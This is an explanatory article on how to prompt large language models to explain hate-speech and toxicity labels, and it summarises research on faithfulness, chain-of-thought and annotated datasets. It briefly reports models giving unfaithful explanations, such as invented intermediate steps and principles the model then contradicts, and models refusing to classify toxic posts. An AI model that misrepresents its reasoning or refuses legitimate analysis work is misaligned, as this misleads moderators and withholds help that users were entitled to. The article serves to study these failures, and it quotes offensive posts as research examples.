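# Prompting methods for eliciting explanations from large language models

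## What it means to ask a language model for an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use the models to sort writing, for instance to pick out abusive comments, and to produce reasons for the sorting. In this line of research, an explanation is model-generated free text that gives reasons for a judgement about an input text. Social media moderators can use these reasons when deciding which posts stay up, and users can use them to understand why their posts were taken down.

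The prompt is the text a person gives the model, and the label is the verdict under discussion, such as hateful or non-hateful. Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the text to be explained. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) used prompts of this kind with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Each prompt opened with four demonstrations, each made up of a tweet, a question ("Please explain why this tweet is hateful?") and an answer. The tweet of interest came last, with the same question and the answer left blank. The study defined hateful speech as speech that attacks a person or group over race, religion, gender, disability or another identity factor. Without such a definition, two people have no agreed way to settle whether a label applies.

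GPT-3 filled in the blank by continuing the text. A model of this type assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words called tokens), adds one to the text, and runs again on the longer text. It can still plan ahead while writing one word at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of the internal computations of the company's model Claude, found that Claude chose the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ends in that word. According to *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a model that has only learned to predict text needs examples of explanations before it can write coherent ones, whereas a model also trained to follow instructions can explain on request without examples.

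### Three requests that look alike

The word "explain" in a prompt can mean three different tasks. Suppose the text to be explained is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) uses to show how a statement can insult by implication. The paper points out that most listeners will infer that women candidates are less qualified.

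A user might prompt a model to explain why a sentence about hiring women is harmless. The model could answer that the speaker only wants every candidate to meet the same bar. If the user changes "harmless" to "harmful", the same model could answer that the sentence assumes hiring women means lowering the bar. Both answers are assigned-label explanations, because the prompt specified the verdict. Neither shows which verdict the model would have reached on its own.

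Another prompt might ask the model to decide whether the sentence is harmful and then explain why. If the model writes "harmful" and then gives the argument about the lowered bar, that argument is a self-explanation because it justifies a label that the model chose.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out steps before its conclusion. The steps might be that the sentence mentions women, that it contains no slur or threat, and that it nonetheless links women to lower standards. The verdict that follows could differ from the one the model gives when it answers immediately.

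Some notation makes the difference exact. Let $x$ be the text, $y$ the label and $e$ the explanation.

- Assigned label: the prompt supplies $y$, and the model draws $e$ from $p(e \mid x, y)$.
- Self-explanation: the model draws $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$, then $e$ from $p(e \mid x, y)$.
- Reasons first: the model draws $e$ from $p(e \mid x)$, then $y$ from $p(y \mid x, e)$.

Once a label is in the text, the model writes what is likely to follow, and it does this in much the same way whether it chose the label or the prompt supplied it. Nobody can therefore tell an assigned-label explanation from a self-explanation just by reading it, so a moderator who sees "This tweet is hateful because..." needs to know what the prompt was.

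Models are good at defending labels they are given, including wrong ones. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), models asked to explain an incorrect answer argued for it convincingly, often by reframing the question or picking details that suited the answer. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) used this ability in *SMARTER*. They prompted two models to explain both the correct and incorrect labels for posts from hate speech datasets, then used the explanations of incorrect labels as the bad examples in further training. However, models do not always follow the assigned label. When both models were asked to explain the correct label of 384 posts, the labels were consistent for 342. For the other 42, the models relied on what they had learned in earlier training.

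The order of label and reasons matters because a language model chooses each word based only on the words before it. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) notes that when the label comes first, the explanation cannot influence it under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word. When the reasons come first, they can influence the label but don't have to. When Claude was given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, Anthropic observed it working backwards from the hint and inventing intermediate steps that led to that answer.

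An instruction to explain can shift the label even when the explanation comes afterwards, because the instruction is in the prompt from the start. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking for explanations changes how accurately models predict. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Even if the prompt demands the label first, such a model reasons before giving it, and the explanation that follows the label is a second text that may not match the earlier reasoning.

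### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Researchers judge explanations mainly on plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other.

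A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually reached it. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the method children learn in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But when Anthropic traced the model's computation, it found that one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. Claude's explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is right, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it.

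The gap matters more when the model gives a principle as its explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, though anyone who had read its first explanation would have predicted that it would drive on.

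An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, though this is discussed less often. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) notes that some hate speech detectors flag harmless comments because they mention a group that is often attacked. For such a detector, "I flagged this because it contains the word Muslim" would be a faithful explanation, even though it is a terrible reason to flag a comment. It would also be more useful to engineers than a polished paragraph about tone, because they could see what to fix.

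Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader cannot tell when an explanation is unfaithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, however the question is worded. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

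Researchers disagree about how faithful self-explanations are. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them "questionably faithful", partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no separate access to how it made that prediction. Mayne and colleagues are more hopeful because they found that, across 18 models, self-explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behaviour. Self-explanations helped more than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones, although 5 to 15% of them were highly misleading. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no self-knowledge, and fits better with Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

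An assigned-label explanation argues for a label that the prompt supplied. The model made no decision for the explanation to reflect, so readers can ask whether the argument is sound, but not whether it gives the model's real reasons for choosing the label.

### The datasets behind the research

Researchers had to collect human explanations of why posts were hateful before they could prompt a model for its own and check the result. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe in free text the stereotype that an offensive post implied. Two later datasets appear throughout the research.

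HateXplain, by Mathew and colleagues, contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a smaller network with a documented white-supremacist community. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. If the majority labelled a post hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. These highlights, called rationales, cover five or six words of a typical post. The researchers found posts by searching for a list of suspect terms, so even posts labelled normal can contain slurs.

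In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied hate that avoids such terms. They took tweets posted by American hate groups between 2015 and 2017, filtered out the openly abusive ones, and had three crowdworkers sort roughly 19,000 of the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. After adding examples of the rarer kinds, they had 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets. Two annotators wrote the target group and the implied statement for each one.

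An early prompt for explaining hate speech appeared in a September 2022 preprint, later published as *Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023). It used the words "It is hateful because:" to lead small models into an explanation. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first large human evaluation of such explanations, with 2,400 participants. Other researchers ask models for output closer to the HateXplain highlights. In *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 list the derogatory words and other rationales in a post, and found considerable overlap with the human choices.

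### Why harmful and benign text is a demanding test

Everybody agrees on the answer to a sum, but people often disagree about whether a post is hate speech, so even the label to be explained can be in doubt. In HateXplain, 919 posts received three different labels from their three annotators. Agreement over the whole dataset was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Mathew and colleagues note that this was much higher than in other hate speech datasets. In Latent Hatred, all three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets.

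Majority votes hide some of this but don't fix it. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in the field reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about identity groups. They reviewed only the posts where the classifier disagreed, so the figure doesn't estimate the dataset's overall error rate. Still, if their judgement is right, more than one in six test labels is problematic. An explanation for the "wrong" label may therefore reflect a view that a reasonable annotator holds, which is why Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against measuring explanations by a single human reference.

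Much of the disagreement comes from context missing from the text. ElSherief and colleagues quote the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". From a stranger, it would be a mild joke about labour policy, but it came from a hate group, so they read it as an attack on Disney for supposedly hiring people who are not white. A speaker's identity can also make words less offensive. Sap and colleagues point to slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for use among themselves. A model that sees only the text lacks this context, as did the HateXplain annotators, who saw posts without usernames, links or pictures. Mathew and colleagues list the missing context as the first limitation of their work.

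The two verdicts also need different kinds of argument, as Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. One good reason, such as a threat, is enough to show that a text is toxic, but showing that it is not toxic takes all the reasons together, because dropping any of them leaves open a way the text might do harm. The four models they tested generally failed to reflect this difference when questioned about their own reasons. A non-toxic verdict depends on the absence of slurs, threats and attacks on a group, and the Disney tweet would pass all of those checks on its surface.

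The datasets offer little help with explanations of benign verdicts. HateXplain has no highlights for normal posts, and Latent Hatred has implied statements only for hateful ones. Human annotators recorded at length why texts are harmful but almost never why they are harmless, so there is no human explanation to compare with a model's explanation of a benign verdict.

A tweet that Wang and colleagues took from HateXplain shows most of these difficulties. It begins, "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting something". On a benign reading, the writer is answering a complaint about their tweets by saying that Nazis are the more urgent problem, and the only group named is one the writer wants banned. On a harmful reading, the writer makes light of Nazism by using it as a debating point, and brushes off people with a genuine concern as overreacting. Which reading is right depends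 on what the writer had been tweeting and who had objected, neither of which is clear from the tweet.

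## Asking why a text is harmful or benign

In a direct why-question, the user gives the model a text and a label and asks why the label applies. Wang and colleagues used the words "Please explain why this tweet is hateful", and replaced "hateful" with "non-hateful" to get an explanation for the opposite label. The model returns a short argument about what the tweet says or implies, whom it concerns, and why the label follows. Two such answers together averaged 75 words, so a single one is only a couple of sentences long.

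### The template, part by part

The prompt gave GPT-3 four demonstrations, separated by rows of hash signs, followed by the target tweet and an empty answer slot. GPT-3 would most likely fill that slot with an answer that matched the earlier four in length, tone and form.

In the paper's printed demonstration, the tweet insults a "jihadi terrorist country", and the answer is that this "mocks Pakistan's status as a haven for terrorists". A model can learn useful habits from this example, such as restating the label and giving the reason immediately, but it can also learn bad ones. The tweet as printed never names Pakistan, so the answer adds a fact from elsewhere without giving a source. The answer also treats the insult as true by referring to the country's "status" as a haven for terrorists as if nobody disputed it.

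In the same illustration, the tweet to be explained is "so did the nazis", a reply to a message that the prompt leaves out. According to the answer printed beneath it, the tweet trivialises the Holocaust and the suffering of Jewish people. That may be right, but the writer could also have been condemning somebody by comparing them to the Nazis, and the four words alone aren't enough to tell which. Like the demonstration, the answer consists of the label, the word "because", a verb of belittling and a group.

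Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the demonstration answers. They had it explain tweets from HateXplain without any demonstrations, then kept explanations that were fluent, sound, informative and persuasive. This takes little effort and gives the model examples in a style it already writes well, but it also teaches the model to argue for a conclusion. An honest answer such as "this depends on what the writer was replying to" would probably have been rejected as unpersuasive, and none of the four criteria covers whether the label was right. The researchers later had participants rate the finished explanations on the same four qualities, so the selection may account for some of the high ratings.

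Anyone writing demonstrations for a new task can also select for other qualities. Answers that quote the words they rely on teach the model to quote. A demonstration whose answer points out that the label doesn't fit at least shows the model that it can object. Demonstrations for benign texts matter too, because if the demonstrations only explain attacks, the model has no example to follow when explaining why a text doesn't contain one.

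Demonstrations can improve one model's labels and worsen another's. Nghiem and colleagues gave several commercial models 16 examples per label and measured how well they labelled HateXplain posts. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms and is averaged over the labels. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 without examples and 0.29 with them, and its score ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on which examples were drawn. GPT-5-chat improved from 0.56 to 0.62. These figures are for labels rather than explanations, but they are still a reason to compare results with and without demonstrations.

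### A question that contains its answer

The question "Why is this tweet hateful?" assumes that the tweet is hateful. A person who could see that it wasn't would object to the question. The prompt did little to elicit such an objection from GPT-3, because the label goes unchallenged in the printed demonstration and nothing in the prompt calls for a comparison with the other label.

GPT-3 explained the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet differently depending on whether the question contained "hateful" or "non-hateful". With "hateful", it answered that the tweet plays down the severity of Nazi ideology and suggests that people concerned about it are overreacting. It added that this ideology had killed millions and deserved to be taken seriously. With "non-hateful", it answered that the tweet makes no "negative or derogatory statements about Nazis" and only suggests that the government should ban Nazis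 before worrying about somebody's tweets.

Neither answer is very good. The one that calls the tweet hateful reverses its meaning, since a writer who wants Nazis banned first is hardly playing them down. The one that calls it non-hateful reaches the more natural verdict, but its reasoning is strange. Wanting to ban Nazis is surely a negative statement about them, but that would be no reason to call the tweet hateful. GPT-3 also added the government, and the tweet may just as well be addressing Twitter. Yet each answer reads smoothly, and a moderator who saw only one would have no hint that the other existed.

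A little probability shows how much such an answer is worth as evidence. Let $F$ be the event that the model produces a fluent argument for "hateful". Seeing $F$ should make a moderator more confident in that label only to the extent that the ratio

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{hateful})}{P(F \mid \text{not hateful})}$$

is above 1. If the model argues fluently for whatever label it receives, the ratio is close to 1 and the argument's existence says almost nothing about the tweet. The quality of the argument may say a bit more, because Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did worse when the assigned label contradicted the dataset's. But a moderator needs both arguments to notice the difference.

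Assigned-label explanations still have good uses. When a human moderator has already removed a post, the label is settled, and a model can draft the message that explains the removal to the user, provided the moderator checks that the draft gives the actual grounds. The model may have found a different argument for the same verdict. Assigned labels are also useful for collecting arguments on both sides of a disputed case, or for helping a user find the best argument for an appeal. A prompt for the moderator's task could read: "A moderator has judged the post below hateful under the attached rule. Explain in two sentences how the rule applies, and quote the words that matter. If the rule does not cover the post, say so." Unlike the original template, this prompt lets the model answer that the rule doesn't apply.

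Asking why a text is harmful or benign doesn't reveal why a model classified it that way. Suppose that a classifier flags the Nazi tweet and a developer then asks a language model why the tweet is hateful. The language model would give the same answer if the classifier had flagged the tweet by accident. Using the same model for both steps doesn't solve this, because a new prompt with the label filled in contains no information about how the model arrived at it.

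### Asking for a decision first

The simplest fix is to leave the label out of the question. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) asked ChatGPT to answer yes or no to whether a post was "implicitly hateful", and added "Explain why in one sentence." They ran the prompt three times on each of 795 tweets labelled as implicit hate in the Latent Hatred dataset, with a new chat session for every tweet so that earlier answers had no influence. By majority vote across the three runs, ChatGPT called 636 of the tweets hateful, 146 not hateful and 13 uncertain. The sample had no benign tweets, so the 80% agreement doesn't show how often ChatGPT would call a harmless tweet hateful.

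In one tweet, a user wondered whether "identitarianism" had a better future than the alt-right label, and mentioned Identity Evropa, a white supremacist group. ChatGPT gave a different verdict on the tweet in each of three runs. In one it answered yes, because the post promotes a white-centric future. In another it answered no, because the post only asks for an opinion about two ideologies. In the third it said the case was unclear, despite the instruction to answer yes or no. The reason it gave matched the verdict each time. A single run would not have shown this variation, so it is worth repeating the question a few times and allowing "unclear" as an answer.

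Huang and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT had disagreed with the dataset, and scored their judgements from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful). The average was −0.41 for the tweet alone and −0.52 with ChatGPT's explanation. Adding the implied statement from Latent Hatred instead raised the average to 0.29, on the hateful side of the scale. Annotators had written those statements for tweets already labelled "implicit hate", so they are a human version of the assigned-label explanation. ChatGPT's explanations had less room to shift judgements, since most readers already agreed with them.

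To get a decision followed by a justification, a prompt has to put the label before the explanation in its output format, whatever the order of the instructions. Nghiem and colleagues used two prompts with almost the same wording. One lists all the labels with their definitions and tells the model to pick one, while the other supplies a single label and its definition. Both specify an output with the explanation on one line and the label on the next, so the model writes its reasons first even when it is free to choose the label.

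The label line is useful even when the prompt has fixed the label. It showed the researchers that their models sometimes did not follow the assigned label. Without it, the explanations in those cases would have looked like ordinary answers to the question.

### Asking for a list of reasons

Mothilal and colleagues asked a model "Is the below TEXT toxic?" and told it to state its decision clearly, then give a numbered list of specific reasons that were "non-redundant and jointly sufficient". A list is easier to check than a paragraph because a reader can reject one reason and keep another. It suits benign verdicts especially well, since those depend on several reasons together.

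For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged that a passage about Indiana Jones setting out to "kick as much Nazi ass as he can" was non-toxic. It gave three reasons: the Nazis are the villains of the story, the phrase is a common idiom, and the tone is that of an adventure film. Each reason addresses a different possible objection to the passage, and a reader can check each one against the text.

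Models also tend to pad lists of reasons. For example, a smaller Llama model judging a stereotype about Chinese people on bicycles gave three reasons that all came down to the stereotype. The researchers found that reasons for toxic verdicts were more repetitive than reasons for non-toxic ones in almost all their comparisons. A toxic verdict needs only one solid reason, but a model that is writing a list has to fill the other items too.

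In the same study, the researchers gave each list back to the model that wrote it and asked whether the text called for any further reason. The 70-billion-parameter model answered no for most texts, usually more than 90%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama answered no for roughly half, but went on to add reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, called its list sufficient only three times across five datasets of 1,024 texts each. With small models, the number of reasons is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the case. A prompt for small models could ask for the single strongest reason when the verdict is harmful, and keep the list for benign verdicts.

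### Asking for fields, from Chain of Explanation onwards

Another approach is to require particular information, such as the targeted group. It goes back to *Latent Hatred*, in which ElSherief and colleagues trained a model to continue each tweet with the group it targets and then the statement it implies. In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang and colleagues add wording to introduce each piece. Their template starts with "Given Text:" and the tweet, then "Is the text hateful? Yes", then "The target group is:" with the group filled in, and finally "It is hateful because:", which the model completes with its explanation.

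They fine-tuned five small models, training them further on examples of this template. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much an explanation's wording overlaps with a human-written one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best model, BART, scored 43.2 without the template and 61.8 with it.

Most of this large gain came from the target group, which human annotators had supplied. When the researchers removed one part of the template at a time, BART fell to 45.5 without the target group, nearly back to where it started, but scored 61.9 without the line that declares the text hateful. Every tweet in the data was hateful, so that line never changed and gave the model no information about a particular tweet. Part of the gain is probably mechanical, since a statement about immigrants tends to contain the word "immigrants", and a model that receives the word can repeat it.

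The paper's own example supports some caution about the generated explanations. The tweet said that illegal immigrants are not Americans, and the human-written implication was that they should get deported. BART generated "Immigrants are taking over society", which names the right group but makes a claim that isn't in the tweet. Three research assistants rated a sample of explanations on a scale of 1 to 7. They found the generated ones less informative than the human ones (4.48 against 5.20) but about as clear.

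Later researchers treated these fields differently. Huang and colleagues dropped the target line when they moved to ChatGPT. *HARE* (2023) argues that training on annotations of a post's target and implied statement does little to improve a model's understanding, because there is a logical gap between the post and the annotations. It uses step-by-step reasoning to fill that gap. In *HateMirage*, Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) kept the fields and had GPT-4 fill them in for 4,530 hateful comments that spread debunked claims. The model wrote who the target was, what the commenter intended and what the comment might lead to. A reader can usually check the target, but intent is harder to check because a comment seldom makes clear what its writer wanted. Some of the published implications, such as that a comment could fuel public anger against its target, would apply to many hateful comments.

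*SPAR-Hate* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a recent version as a baseline, in which the model decides whether the text is harmful. The model must give a rationale, the target, the words that serve as evidence, and a 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful, all in JSON, a format that other software can read. If the text names no target, the model must write that the target is implicit. One of the two solved examples is a rude remark about dogs labeled 0, which shows that an insult with a target can still be harmless. However, neither example includes the required rationale. Prompt writers should avoid such mismatches because a model may copy the example and skip the field.

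Fields for quoted words, targeted group and conclusion make an explanation much easier to check. Software can search the post for the quotation, and *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores explanations partly on these three elements. However, a model tends to fill in any field it is given. In the Nazi tweet, the only group available is the Nazis, and once the model has written "target: Nazis", the rest of its explanation may treat them as victims. Allowing "none" as a value avoids this problem, and benign texts need that option most.

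### How why-answers go wrong

Some explanations consist mostly of stock phrases. The answer about "so did the nazis" ends by calling the tweet "offensive and insensitive", which would be true of almost anything labelled hateful. Explanations of benign verdicts use stock phrases too. Ministral-8B judged the sentence "the notion that science is a male endeavor is scientifically sound" to be non-toxic on the grounds that it attacks nobody personally, discusses a scientific idea and doesn't promote harm. Much politely worded prejudice would also meet those criteria. A quick test is to move the explanation to another post with the same label. If it still reads well there, it isn't specific to the original post.

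Too much detail in an explanation can be as bad a sign as too little. In *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026), 18 people who work on hate speech and online safety rated explanations in English, French and Greek. They complained most often about irrelevant information and wordiness. When the system had misjudged a text, its explanation tended to include extra material to justify the decision. Explanations also sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. The writing was usually fluent even when the content was weak. In Greek, where false alarms were more common, Claude's explanations averaged 3.35 out of 5 for content but 4.12 for fluency. An explanation that seems padded or exaggerated is therefore a reason to reread the original post.

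Models also sometimes refuse to answer. Mothilal and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama did so in about 3% of cases. When asked to judge whether a text that condoned the harassment of women was toxic and give reasons, it replied that it could not generate toxic text. A person would easily recognise this as a refusal, but a program that searches for the word "toxic" could count it as a verdict. Liartis and colleagues found that safety restrictions interfered with their use of a standard Llama model of the same size, so they used a differently trained version. If refusals are concentrated among the worst posts, discarding them would leave explanations for a milder set of texts.

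Nghiem and colleagues found several kinds of contradiction between explanations and labels in the output of their fine-tuned models. In one case, Llama's explanation described a post as using "queer" in a derogatory way, which demeaned people for their sexual orientation and met the definition of hate speech, but ended with "Therefore, the post is labeled as 'Normal.'" One possible cause is the training data, since HateXplain has posts with slurs that annotators labelled normal. T5, an older and smaller model, sometimes made the reverse error. Its output labelled a post "Not Hate", gave reasons for this, and ended by stating that the post did not meet the criteria for "Not Hate".

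Contradictions are harder to see when the labels are close in meaning. Llama's explanation described a post about a border wall as ironic because it sarcastically suggested that the wall should also keep out merpeople. Llama then labeled the post "Threatening", although "Irony" was on the list. The explanation and the label are each plausible alone, and a moderator in a hurry would probably read only one of them.

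To count such cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini only the label and the explanation, and asked it to answer in one word whether the explanation supported the label, contradicted it, was too vague to tell, or was missing. One of the researchers judged 150 of the same cases and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o-mini. Contradictions made up 0.4% to 3.6% of the output, depending on the model and dataset. These models had extra training in explaining labels, so a model without it could well do worse. When the label and explanation contradict each other, either could be wrong, so a person should review the post.

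This check is practical to run on every explanation, but it only detects explanations that fail to support their label. On HateXplain, Llama's explanations supported its labels 97.5% of the time before the researchers trained it on T5's output, while the labels reached a macro-F1 of no more than 0.64. Many of the posts that Llama mislabelled must therefore have had explanations that supported the wrong label.

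## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way to get better answers to arithmetic problems, and researchers only later used it to explain judgements about harmful text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, using demonstrations that included the working. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the demonstrations gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On a benchmark of school maths problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they gave only answers.

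In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) elicited step-by-step reasoning without demonstrations. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it write out its reasoning. A second prompt repeated the question and the reasoning, and ended with an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete. This method raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Judging whether a tweet is hate speech is arguably closer to everyday knowledge than to arithmetic, so these early results gave little reason to expect that step-by-step reasoning would improve such judgments.

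### Steps before the label or after it

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning has to come before the answer. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored about the same as with no reasoning at all. It also did no better when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which added length without content. The gain seems to have depended on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer.

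The main choice in a step-by-step prompt is therefore where the label goes. If the steps come first, the model could reach different labels by writing different steps, and its overall probability of choosing a label $y$ for a text $x$ is an average over every set of steps $e$ it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e)$$

If the prompt supplies the label, the steps can make the argument longer and more detailed, but they can't change the verdict.

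Wang and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning by starting the answer to their direct why-question with "Let's think step-by-step." Kojima and colleagues had used nearly the same phrase to help a model find an answer, but Wang and colleagues' question already gave GPT-3 the label, so the model only had to explain it.

GPT-3's steps towards the label "hateful" for the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet start reasonably. The first is that the writer clearly believes Nazis should be banned, and the second is that whoever is worried about the tweet cares more about stopping the writer than about banning Nazis. The conclusion is that the tweet is hateful because it "downplays the seriousness of Nazis", which contradicts the first step. If the label had not been fixed in advance, the first step might have led to the opposite one.

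The steps towards "non-hateful" fit together better. GPT-3 quotes the tweet, describes it as suggesting something more productive than worrying about the writer's tweets, and finds no hateful statements about Nazis. But most of this only restates the tweet, and none of the steps address whether the tweet attacks anybody else.

Even when the label is fixed, the steps give a reader more to check. The short "hateful" answer contains only the claim that the tweet plays down Nazi ideology, while the longer one also contains the evidence against that claim. A moderator can read the steps first and then decide which verdict they support.

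Supplying the label in the prompt suits some purposes, such as generating training data. Nghiem and colleagues did this, asking the model to argue for the label step by step from its definition. A moderator who wants help deciding about a post needs a different prompt, such as: "State what the writer wants, whom they are addressing, and which groups they criticise or defend. Then decide whether the post attacks a group under the definition below. Give the verdict last."

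Putting the label last doesn't guarantee that it will be more accurate. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares label-first and label-last prompts on five datasets, including collections of scientific and health claims. The order made a significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy on three of them, and label-first prompts mostly did slightly better. It made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

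### Training a detector on written steps

In 2023, *HARE* used both orders in one system. It asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether a post was offensive and explain why, starting with "Let's explain step by step," then gave the model its own steps and asked for the label again. *HARE* used the steps to train a smaller model if the new label matched the human one, and otherwise trained it on the human label alone. In a second version, the prompt also included human annotators' notes on the target group and implied statement, so GPT-3.5 only had to fill in the reasoning between the post and those notes.

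The smaller models learned to write the label before the steps, but training on the steps still made their labels more accurate. On posts from *Social Bias Frames*, Flan-T5-large reached 81.7% accuracy when trained on labels alone, 83.5% with the human annotations, and 85.2% with GPT-3.5's freely written steps.

GPT-3.5 itself did worse with steps. Its accuracy on the same posts fell from 80.1% to 73.5%, while its F1 score fell only from 81.8 to 79.1. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that really are offensive, with recall $R$, the share of offensive posts that the model flags:

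$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The two scores imply that, for every 100 posts, the model caught about 5 more offensive ones but wrongly flagged about 12 more harmless ones. On the Latent Hatred tweets, accuracy hardly changed.

Checking only the label also let some odd reasoning into the training data. One joke says that white people own pets because they can't own people any more. The human annotators took it to imply that Black people are inferior or should be slaves. GPT-3.5 also labeled the joke offensive, but one reason it gave was that the joke "perpetuates a harmful stereotype about white people". Because the labels matched, this reasoning would have passed the filter.

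### Guided-CoT and antisemitic posts

"Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, chose the steps themselves and modelled them on how human annotators work. Their prompt, Guided-CoT, supplies the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism with its list of examples. Many governments have adopted this definition, though critics have raised free-speech concerns about it. The prompt then tells the model to:

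1. break the post into chunks and explain what it conveys;
2. identify whether it is sarcasm, criticism, quotation, news, coded language or something similar;
3. check whether the writer is promoting antisemitism or spreading awareness of it;
4. assess whether the post fits the definition and its examples;
5. decide whether the writer's stance is favourable to the Jewish community.

The model finishes with a one-line summary and a yes or no, so all five steps come before the label.

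Patel and colleagues tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, of which human annotators had labelled 1,953 (17%) as antisemitic. A model that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time, so they measured F1 on the antisemitic posts instead of accuracy. In the main comparison, they ran every post 30 times and took the majority verdict to reduce the influence of any one set of steps. They excluded the two Gemma models, which had performed poorly. For the other six, Guided-CoT raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over the plain step-by-step prompt. Llama 8B gained the most, and Llama 70B had the highest score, 0.66.

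On an earlier version of the dataset, Llama 70B reached 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 that other researchers had reported for a GPT-3.5 model specially trained to detect antisemitism. These results may slightly overstate how well the prompt works, because Patel and colleagues designed and evaluated it on the same dataset. They also caution that the steps might not suit other tasks.

Guided-CoT nearly eliminated refusals. With simpler prompts, Llama 8B sometimes refused to classify a post, replying that it couldn't create content promoting antisemitism. With Guided-CoT, it refused just 0.07% of the time, perhaps because the steps made it clearer that the task was analysis.

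The prompt also reduced answers such as "Cannot be determined without context", which the Gemma models gave often and the researchers counted as invalid. This improvement is more doubtful, because such an answer was appropriate for some of the posts. Patel and colleagues agree that some posts needed more context, and the human annotators could look at images, links and replies that the models never saw.

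To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. The most useful were the second, third and fifth, which concern tone, purpose and stance. Breaking the post into chunks helped only Mistral 8B, whose F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44 without that step. Dropping the fourth step, the explicit check against the definition, may have helped most models, perhaps because telling a model to look for a match encourages it to find one. The definition itself stayed in the prompt, so this doesn't mean that models do better without a definition.

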